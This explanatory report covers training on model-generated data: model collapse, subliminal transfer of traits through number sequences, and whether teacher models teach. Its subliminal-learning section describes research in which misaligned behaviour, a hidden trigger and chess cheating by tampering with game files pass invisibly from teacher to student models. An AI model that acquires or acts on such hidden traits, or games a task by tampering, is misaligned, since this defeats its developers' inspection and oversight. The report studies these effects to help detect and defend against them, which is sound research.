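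The data processing inequality does not rule out many other things that are new to a model. Whether a large number is prime follows from arithmetic, so a model could calculate the answer and train on it. The same is true of a new proof, a better chess strategy or a conclusion that combines two known facts. If someone with unlimited computing power could work out an answer from what the models already contain, the inequality does not prevent the models from learning it, though they may lack the computing power or a good enough method.

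Many questions fall between those that need new information, such as who won a football match, and those that need only computation, such as whether a number is prime. Whether a new drug damages the liver may follow from laws of physics and chemistry and facts about the body that a model has already learned. But nobody can do the calculation, so researchers have to test the drug. In such cases, a calculation that a model can't carry out is as serious an obstacle as missing information.

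This also separates two kinds of verifier. A laboratory test provides information about the world that nobody could have derived from the models' parameters. A proof checker's results already follow from the axioms and the rules of logic, so the checker can run inside a closed loop for as long as the developer can pay for the computing. Those results still help a limited model by showing which of its attempts are sound. Machine-made data can therefore take a model furthest without new observations in mathematics and board games, while learning the effects of a drug still requires laboratory tests.

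## Model collapse: repeated training on model outputs

A closed group of models can lose information about the world but can't gain any. When each model in a series trains on the output of the one before, small errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) and distinguish two stages. In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases, the "tails" of the data. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies very little.

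Model collapse here means a loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models. A model that gives repetitive answers may not have collapsed, since a single round of training or a low sampling temperature can have the same effect. A chatbot that always tells the same joke may still assign reasonable probabilities to many others, some of which would appear at a higher temperature. After a collapse, the probabilities themselves are wrong. To detect collapse, researchers have to test successive models on the same real data, including rare cases, because a good average score can hide the loss of those cases.

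### A lost word and a shrinking curve

Suppose one word in every 1,000 is "heron", and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the sample doesn't contain "heron" is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

A model that only counts words would then give "heron" a probability of zero and never write it, so no later model trained only on that output could recover it. If the word survives, the risk of losing it in the next round is similar. When each model learns from 1,000 words written by the previous one, the chance that "heron" has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. A word ten times as common would be missing from the first sample only about once in 23,000 tries.

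Shumailov and colleagues show that a series of such models always ends up producing only one word if it continues long enough. Unlike these counting models, language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word can reappear, but they can still underestimate rare words.

The same thing happens to a bell curve. Suppose a researcher fits one to 100 numbers by maximum likelihood, draws 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, and repeats. Maximum likelihood underestimates the variance by 1% on average, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. After 100 rounds, the expected share of the original variance is

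$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{100}\approx 0.37$$

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still tends to zero. The reason is easier to see in a simpler process that multiplies the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5 each round, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves only 0.75 of the original variance. Over many rounds, the variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

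Both calculations depend on finite samples. Errors can also arise because the model is too simple for the data, such as one bell curve fitted to two separate groups, or because the training procedure is imperfect.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and called the result generation 0. For each 64-token block of the articles, this model generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained generation 1 on that collection and repeated the process through generation 9.

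The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token error. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained on generated text, still learned part of the task but predicted real articles less well. In a second version, the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each round, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained these models for ten passes instead of five, so the real data may not account for all of the difference.

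One prompt was about who designed medieval church towers. The generation 0 model continued it with a muddled passage about church architecture, and the generation 9 model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more text to which the original model would have assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Penalizing repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

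The experiment shows that collapse can begin within a few generations. But the model was small, and the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling. This favours common text before any training takes place.

### Replacing data and adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced the old data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding the new output to it. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. The error on the original kind of story rose when new output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data.

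They also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each round uses T examples with d inputs, and the previous model supplies the new answers, with random noise of variance σ². The expected errors after n rounds are

$$E_{replace}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n$$

$$E_{accumulate}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

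The fraction in front is the error of the first model, which learned only from real data. When data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the examples, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error, and those additions have a finite total. The benefit doesn't come only from having more examples. If a developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each time to match the accumulated total, the error still grows without limit, though slowly. Relative to the first model, the errors are:

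| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Unbounded | Unbounded | 1.64 |

By round 100, the real data make up only 1% of the accumulated set, yet the error has risen by less than two-thirds. Accumulation worked less well for one kind of image generator, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of faces. Its error still rose, though slowly, and the faces it produced lost details such as glasses.

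### Strong model collapse

A bounded error can still be a poor return on a hundred times as much data. If all the data in the regression example had been real, the error would have fallen to 1% of its starting value or less. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied this cost in a single round of training on a mixture. For a simple regression with many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

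$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the truth. Increasing n shrinks the first term but not the second. Dohmatob and colleagues call the resulting plateau strong model collapse, and found that it can occur with as little as 1% synthetic data.

How much the plateau matters depends on its size relative to the error from real data alone. Suppose there are 100 inputs and both σ² and c² are 1. With 10,000 examples, 1% synthetic data raises the error only slightly, from 0.01 to 0.0101. With a million examples, it doubles the error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. With 100 million, the error is about 100 times what it would be with real data alone. Reducing the weight of the synthetic examples helps, but when real data are plentiful, the best weight in this model is close to zero.

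The formula assumes that the synthetic answers contain consistent errors that don't shrink as the dataset grows. Human data with the same errors would cause the same plateau. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and generated children's stories. Moderate amounts of generated text made additional data improve the models more slowly. The researchers expected the plateau but didn't observe it. Other language models had written the "real" stories in both this experiment and the one with TinyStories, so neither directly tested the effect of losing human writing.

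### Eight definitions

Gerstgrasser and colleagues define model collapse as error that keeps growing over successive rounds of training, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as a model's error no longer falling with more data. Accumulating data across rounds can therefore prevent the first kind of collapse without preventing the second.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under three of them, a model collapses if its error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. Under four others, it collapses if its output loses variance, loses rare cases, loses whole categories or includes things that never occur in real data. The last defines collapse as a change in how much additional data help. In one experiment from 2023, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and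 then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that collapse had been avoided.

Different kinds of damage can also have different causes. In the bell-curve example with corrected variance, the expected squared error grows without limit because the mean drifts from its starting point, not because the variance shrinks. After 100 rounds of 100 numbers each, the root-mean-square distance between the mean and its starting point is one original standard deviation.

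Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on developers deleting all their old data after every round. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this isn't an independent assessment of those experiments, but it describes the older ones fairly. They still consider the loss of rare data a real threat, especially to groups of people who appear less often in training text.

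### What a verifier can and cannot prevent

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, and checking the output first can greatly improve the result. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, despite having 50 times as much training data. Selecting examples with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The trained model began to outperform the generator when the verifier scored about 0.6, on a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and a perfect verifier scores 1.

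An imperfect verifier can therefore be useful, but its errors matter more over many rounds. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that, in linear regression, repeated filtering eventually moves the model's estimate to the verifier's. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, the model's first estimate is 7, and the verifier accepts only examples close to 11. The model's error falls from 3 to 0 as its estimate rises to 10, then grows to 1 as the estimate moves on to 11. A developer who looked only at the early rounds would see steady improvement. In their analysis, a stricter verifier changes how fast the model's estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

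They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they became about as clear as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

A filter can't restore what the model has stopped producing. If none of the model's sentences contain "heron", the verifier can't select one that does. A verifier that accepts one kind of correct answer more often than others can speed up the loss of variety, because each round removes more of the alternatives.

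### Networks of models

In practice, a model may learn from several others, which may in turn learn from it. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent this as a network with an arrow from each teacher to each of its students. A stable source is either real data or a model that no longer changes. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, they prove that a model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from any model that no stable source reaches. Otherwise, its error stays within a fixed multiple of the error that the same amount of real data would give.

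In one example, three models form a closed group that learns only from its own members, and a fourth model learns from real data and from one of the three. The fourth collapses too, even if most of its training data are real, because the group's errors grow without limit and keep reaching it. In another example, a fixed model teaches four others, and none of them collapses. If the fixed model starts learning from a student that has no other teacher, the two form a closed pair, and all five models collapse.

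These results apply to an unlimited number of rounds. They assume that every teacher keeps supplying at least a minimum share of its student's data, and that datasets don't grow too quickly. A student that gets 1% of its data from an unstable teacher might do well for many generations. It is also possible for a network that never collapses to pass on a large fixed error.

### The web and actual training practice

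The web is the closest thing to a collapse experiment outside the laboratory, because developers collect text there that earlier models wrote. If a training set were roughly 10% synthetic, like the recent crawl that Pew tested, the plateau in the formula above would be 0.01c², but nobody knows c² for web text. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated.

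Nobody seems to have measured the effect on newer models either. Their better test scores don't settle the question, because developers have changed much else at the same time. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same crawl, one with the suspected machine-written pages and one with those pages replaced by human-written pages on similar subjects, then compare their errors on rare facts and unusual writing as well as their average scores. Machine-written pages might even help, if a stronger model wrote them. Shumailov and colleagues expect an advantage for developers who collected web data before such text became common.

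Collapse is most likely when each generation trains only on the last one's output, nobody checks that output, and the cycle repeats many times without new real data. Large developers meet few of these conditions. They can keep their old collections, filter new ones, and usually mix synthetic text with human text. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. One round of rewriting web pages does not create the closed cycle that the theory describes. The early plateaus in self-play can have causes other than collapse, such as repetitive problems.

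Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof covers the safest case, in which every round of training uses all the accumulated data. But a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose a sample, and the share of real data in it may keep falling. The risk may also be greater for a language with few speakers online. Models could write or translate most of its new pages, with little older text to balance them and few people to notice the mistakes. A model could then lose accuracy in that language while its average score across all languages kept rising.

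## Unintended traits passed from teacher to student

A student trained on a teacher's outputs can pick up traits its developer didn't intend. Some of these traits are visible in the data. If a teacher writes in a confident style, repeats a false claim or refuses harmless requests, a careful reader can find the examples and a developer can remove them. A student that calls itself by its teacher's name has probably learned the name from the teacher's text. Other traits can't be recognised by reading the data. For example, a student can become much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal after training only on lists of numbers written by a teacher that prefers owls.

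Developers can also give a student a trait on purpose, using training content from which a reader could predict the change. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, and a version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions and answers, so their format may not explain the difference. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

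### A preference passed through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the less predictable effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their basic experiment, the researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls", then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining sequences and ask it about its favourite animal. To check whether training on numbers alone changes the answers, they train a control student on numbers from a copy that never received the instruction.

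The effect appeared in OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B. It also appeared when the teacher had learned its preference through fine-tuning, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Misaligned teachers, which behaved in harmful ways their developers would not want, passed on some of that behaviour. But a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

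In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with 10,000 sequences from each teacher. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to actors and politicians. For example, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Other traits transferred poorly. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

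Besides changing the preference, the training made students of animal-loving teachers less likely to give valid answers about animals. Only about half of their replies were valid, compared with about 99% of the Qwen control's.

The teacher's trait was hard to detect in the numbers themselves. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's sequences from the control's, it ranked a biased sequence above a control sequence only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Cloud and colleagues had also failed to identify the trait by showing the data to other language models.

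### The theorem and the handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and one small training step changes the teacher's parameters by $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs at all. If that step changes the student's parameters by $\Delta_S$, then

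$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's step was an ordinary training step, in the direction that reduces its error on some task fastest. Then, to a first approximation, the student's step won't increase the student's error on that task, even if the student's training inputs are unrelated to it.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give a derivation that is short when the student minimises squared error. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and a training step of size η gives

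$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, the teacher's step is (3, 1), and J for some input is (1, −2). The teacher's output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. With η = 0.1, the student's step is (0.1, −0.2). The student's second parameter moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two steps is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the student still ends up slightly closer to the teacher overall.

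The theorem allows the product to be zero, in which case the student learns nothing about the trait. It also covers only one small step. If the student starts far from the teacher, J no longer links the difference in their outputs to the difference in their parameters, and the student can match the outputs in some unrelated way.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) use handwritten digits to show that the effect can last over many training steps. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to read digits using only the ten. The student starts from the same random parameters as the teacher did, but trains only on images of random noise and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, the student read 55% of the test digits correctly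 on average, with a range of 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

Kitkana and Arora found that the student's training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit reading, but leaned towards it 78% of the time. When they removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a general condition for language models: the pushes towards a trait must together outweigh everything else that moves the model along the same direction.

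Transfer is weaker when the student sees less of the teacher. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a teacher to read digits correctly but confuse trousers with sandals in pictures. The student learned only from the teacher's ordinary answers about digits. A small, simple network made the clothing mistake about 41% as often as its teacher. Two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, hardly made it.

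### What the student learns

A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to these activations to change the model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector because doing so helps it predict the numbers the teacher writes. The student acquired almost none of the preference when they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, but the preference did transfer when they used the vector in place of the instruction.

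This account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect on its stated preferences, and none of these preferences transferred through numbers. The account suggests why transfer between models is difficult, because the same vector has different side effects on another model's numbers.

The account does not fit every experiment. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such a vector in students when they had steered the teacher, but not when they had given it an instruction. When they added random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared, transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental connections inside the model carry much of the signal. Noise should have weakened transfer if the numbers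 carried the trait through meaningful associations, such as nines for a cat's nine lives.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrelated data could pass on a capability, not just a simple trait such as a favourite animal. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then fine-tuned a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. When they chose different parameters to train, the student's accuracy reached 59.8%.

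They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on this teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the prompts with men's names. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game's files. Its student, also trained on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for controls.

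In these French and chess results, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position, not just from the written numbers. This can determine whether a skill transfers. When the skill was imitating a small random neural network, a student trained on the probabilities partly learned it, while a student trained only on the written text learned to reply with four numbers, as the task required, but its numbers were no better than a constant guess.

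### A dispute over fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also weakened when the test left out the opening instruction used in training. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

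In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) attribute the peak to poorly chosen learning rates, which set the size of each training step. After they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully trained one 3% of the time. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherently, so 87% shows how large the effect can be, not what a typical developer would see.

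Both more data and penalties that keep a student close to its starting parameters strengthened the transfer, though the penalties might seem a natural defence. Feng and colleagues suggest that these constraints favour simple solutions, and adopting the teacher's preference may be a simpler way to predict its numbers than learning thousands of small adjustments.

Full fine-tuning therefore offers some protection at ordinary scales, but it doesn't always prevent the effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer in Pythia-160M, a small base model, when the researchers trained all its parameters.

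### Teachers from other families

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a shared start is strictly necessary. They trained many students on number sequences and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
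| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these counts were well above chance, so some transfer can occur between unrelated models, but it is usually tiny. Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models remained, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

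Stronger transfer between model families may come from visible content that the filters missed. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests, and a judge model removes any answer that hints at the teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text that people and models could often identify.

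### Filters and paraphrasing

Filters work on traits that show in the text. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a teacher that favoured lions wrote lists of names, and a judge model removed Lionel, Leo and Leon. A list of banned words can't filter out hidden signals. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test that excluded a standard list of offensive words from training, but five of those words became at least a thousand times more probable. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that tracing a trait to particular training examples isn't a reliable remedy either.

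Paraphrasing a teacher's answers can remove a hidden signal, but it can also remove what the student was supposed to learn. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), paraphrasing cut an animal preference from 34% to 5% but also lost much of the gain in mathematics. A paraphraser can also pass on its own preferences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a biased teacher did this by faithfully paraphrasing sentences that another model had written, including sentences that criticised the teacher's favoured animal.

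Unintended traits can also transfer in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues removed texts that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal, but the student still picked up the preference through those probabilities, and in fewer steps than when it trained on numbers the teacher had written. Excluding animal names from the probabilities greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

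This matters for developers who combine specialists trained from the same model, as Ma and colleagues did, because the teachers and student share a starting point. A company that trains on a competitor's answers has less reason to worry about hidden signals, though it can still copy visible errors. Both cases are less extreme than these experiments, which usually give the teacher one strong trait and train the student on little else. Later training might also weaken a hidden trait, as it weakened the visible one in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment.

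### What a dataset's content determines

These results show that what a model learns from a dataset depends on the combination of the exact tokens, the model's parameters and the training method, not just on what the data means to a reader. An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of each number the teacher generates, so the sequences contain some information about the instruction. A student with the same starting parameters as the teacher can use that information, but a reader or an unrelated model usually can't.

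The same is true of useful abilities. In their experiment on unprompted text, Alemohammad and colleagues found that the small Qwen model learned more from its own text than from a Llama model's. They also tested the reverse, and the Llama model learned no more from Qwen's text than from its own, so Qwen's text was not better in general.

A teacher can pass on a trait without writing anything. Feng and colleagues also tested a method called logit-linear selection, in which the teacher only scores pairs of existing answers. The developer keeps the pairs for which giving the teacher an instruction such as "You love owls" most increases its preference for the answer already marked as better. A student trained on these pairs can acquire the trait, so using a model to select training data carries some of the same risk as using it to write the data.

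Developers therefore have to examine the student as well as the data, and one direct question may not reveal an inherited trait. Feng and colleagues found that some students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in everyday replies. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up a related trait, such as a preference for a similar colour, more strongly than the teacher's actual trait.

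The change can also appear in images. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a student trained on numbers to interpret prompts for an image generator, and the generator then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often. They could identify the trait of nearly every student from its parameters alone, including traits that never appeared in the pictures.

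## What learning means when the teacher is artificial

A student model that prefers owls after training on lists of numbers has learned something, but it is odd to say that anyone taught it, because in ordinary speech teaching means acting for the pupil's sake. Learning and teaching therefore need separate definitions.

In his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell says a program learns from experience if its performance on a class of tasks, according to some measure, improves with that experience. The experience can come from a person, a model or a game, so by this definition a student whose scores improve with it has learned, regardless of its teacher. But the result depends on which measure someone chooses. The student model that learned to praise itself in its answers scored higher with its biased judge but lower with the original one.

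*Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (Caro and Hauser, 1992) proposed a definition of teaching for biologists. According to *The origins of pedagogy* (2013), the definition says an animal teaches if it changes its behaviour in the presence of a naive observer, is worse off for doing so or at least gains no immediate benefit, and helps the observer learn more efficiently than it otherwise would. Some ants meet all three conditions. An ant that knows the way to food leads a nestmate that doesn't, and waits when the follower stops. This makes the leader's journey about four times slower, but the follower learns the route, according to Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?*.

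The definition doesn't require the ant to understand what it is doing. Caro and Hauser argue that a teacher need not respond to the pupil's changing skills or attribute mental states to it, because natural selection could favour guidance without either. This makes the definition reasonable to try on AI models, though doing so extends their work beyond animals. Thornton and McAuliffe (2012), in *Teaching can teach us a lot*, respond to researchers who find the definition too restrictive, and *How to learn about teaching* (2014) describes wide disagreement about what counts as teaching.

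### Whether a teacher model teaches

A model with fixed parameters that answers a list of questions for distillation does not teach in Caro and Hauser's sense, because it would write the same answers even if no student trained on them. On-policy distillation looks more like teaching, since the teacher scores what the student wrote, but the teacher would give the same scores to identical text written by an expert.

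But fixed parameters don't always mean fixed behaviour. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave models a task designed for human teachers. A learner moves down a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, and can reveal one connection. Suppose a better route uses two connections and would earn the learner 10 more points. The learner's path suggests a 75% chance that only the upper connection is unknown and a 20% chance that only the lower one is. Revealing the upper connection then gains 7.5 points on average, while revealing the lower one gains 2, even if the lower one leads straight to the biggest reward.

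Most of the models made the choices a teacher would make after working out what the learner was missing. That explanation fit their choices better than simple rules such as pointing to large rewards, which some of the human teachers seemed to follow. Asking the models to mark the connections the learner probably didn't know did not reliably help them and sometimes made them worse, although it had helped people teach better. Because the learner was hypothetical, the experiment tests whether a model can adapt its help to a learner, but not whether a real student learns from it.

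A developer can go further and train the teacher for the purpose. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model both the question and its solution, and rewarded it for explanations that helped a student model. Leaving out some extra terms for the least favourable tokens, the reward for an explanation t of question q with solution s is

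$$r=\overline{\log \pi_{student}(s\mid q,t)}-\lambda\,\overline{D_{KL}\big(\pi_{teacher}(\cdot\mid q,s)\,\|\,\pi_{student}(\cdot\mid q)\big)}$$

The bars denote averages over tokens. The log probability is high if the student assigns the solution a high probability given the explanation. The KL divergence, measured at each token of the explanation, is high if the student would have assigned the teacher's steps a low probability given only the question. Without this penalty, the teacher could just state the answer. If the answer is 7, and the teacher gives "7" a probability close to 1 where the student would have given it 0.01, the divergence at that token is about 4.6. If the student would have given the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, the divergence is only about 0.7.

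Cetin and colleagues then fine-tuned students on about 17,000 of the explanations. A 7-billion-parameter student's average on three tests rose from 39.2% to 49.5%, compared with 46.6% for a student trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model nearly 100 times the size of this teacher. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 73.2%, against 71.5% with R1's reasoning. The leads are modest, and on AIME 2024 each amounts to one question out of 30. A separate test gives better evidence that the reward measures how well an explanation teaches. The researchers sorted explanations into 16 sets by reward and trained a student on each. Students trained on higher-reward sets generally did better, with a correlation above 0.89.

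This teacher comes close to passing Caro and Hauser's test. It helps students learn, and training has adjusted its behaviour to a pupil. But that pupil never changed, and after training the teacher writes the same explanation for every student. Cetin and colleagues leave training the teacher and student together to future work. In the earlier *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), a teacher program did follow a student through its training, choosing the student's next practice task or the size of its training steps. The teacher's reward depended on how much the student improved.

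The condition about benefit is harder to apply. If a reward is a benefit, a teacher rewarded for its student's progress fails the condition. If a reward is only a number that an algorithm uses to change parameters, no model has anything to gain or lose, so every model meets it. The definition's purpose is a better guide. Caro and Hauser wanted to separate teaching from cases in which an animal learns by watching another that takes no active part. Cetin and colleagues' teacher was trained to help its student, so it belongs with the ant that waits as an example of teaching.

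### Five ways to learn from a teacher

Even a good teacher can help in different ways. A music pupil can copy a phrase, hear a rule about fingering, play and be corrected, answer questions about what sounds wrong, or experiment alone. The training methods in the earlier sections can be placed among these, although the placing is partly a matter of judgement:

| How the student learns | What it receives | Examples |
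|---|---|---|
| Copying | Something to reproduce | Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers; matching its probabilities |
| Being told | Facts or rules to use in its own answers | Synthetic textbooks; rewritten encyclopedia articles |
| Being corrected | A response to its own attempt | On-policy distillation; human and AI feedback |
| Being drawn out | Questions it can answer with some effort | Problems from a proposer; a curriculum; tutoring |
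| Discovering | Rules, or a check on the result | Reinforcement learning with a verifier; AlphaGo Zero; hide-and-seek |

Copying and being told can involve the same training step, next-token prediction, but they differ in what the student can do afterwards. In the biography experiment, the model at first only copied the text. After training on varied versions, it could use the facts, as a person can after being told them.

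Whether a student is being corrected or making a discovery depends on how much the feedback reveals. Scores for every token show the student which steps to change, while R1-Zero received only one score per attempt and had to find a better method itself. A student can also learn to make better use of correction. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a student attempts a mathematics or programming problem, and a fixed teacher with information the student lacks responds over several turns. Training favours conversations that end in a valid solution, so the student practises learning from the teacher's comments.

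### A table, a familiar question and the boy in the *Meno*

A program that is shown pairs of three-digit numbers with their products could store each product in a table. There are 900 × 900, or 810,000, such pairs. By Mitchell's definition the program learns, because its score on those pairs rises with every new entry. Once the table is full, the program makes no mistakes on three-digit numbers, and there are no unseen pairs left to test it on. But it can't multiply two four-digit numbers, because it has learned a set of products rather than how to multiply.

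A student that succeeds only on familiar forms of a question has still learned more than memorized answers. Suppose it can find 15% of any number when the question is worded like "What is 15% of 80?", but fails when asked how much a 15% discount saves on an 80-euro coat. It can handle numbers it has never seen, so it has a capability, but a narrower one than "it understands percentages" suggests. Children often learn this way too. A description of what the student has learned needs to say which questions it can answer.

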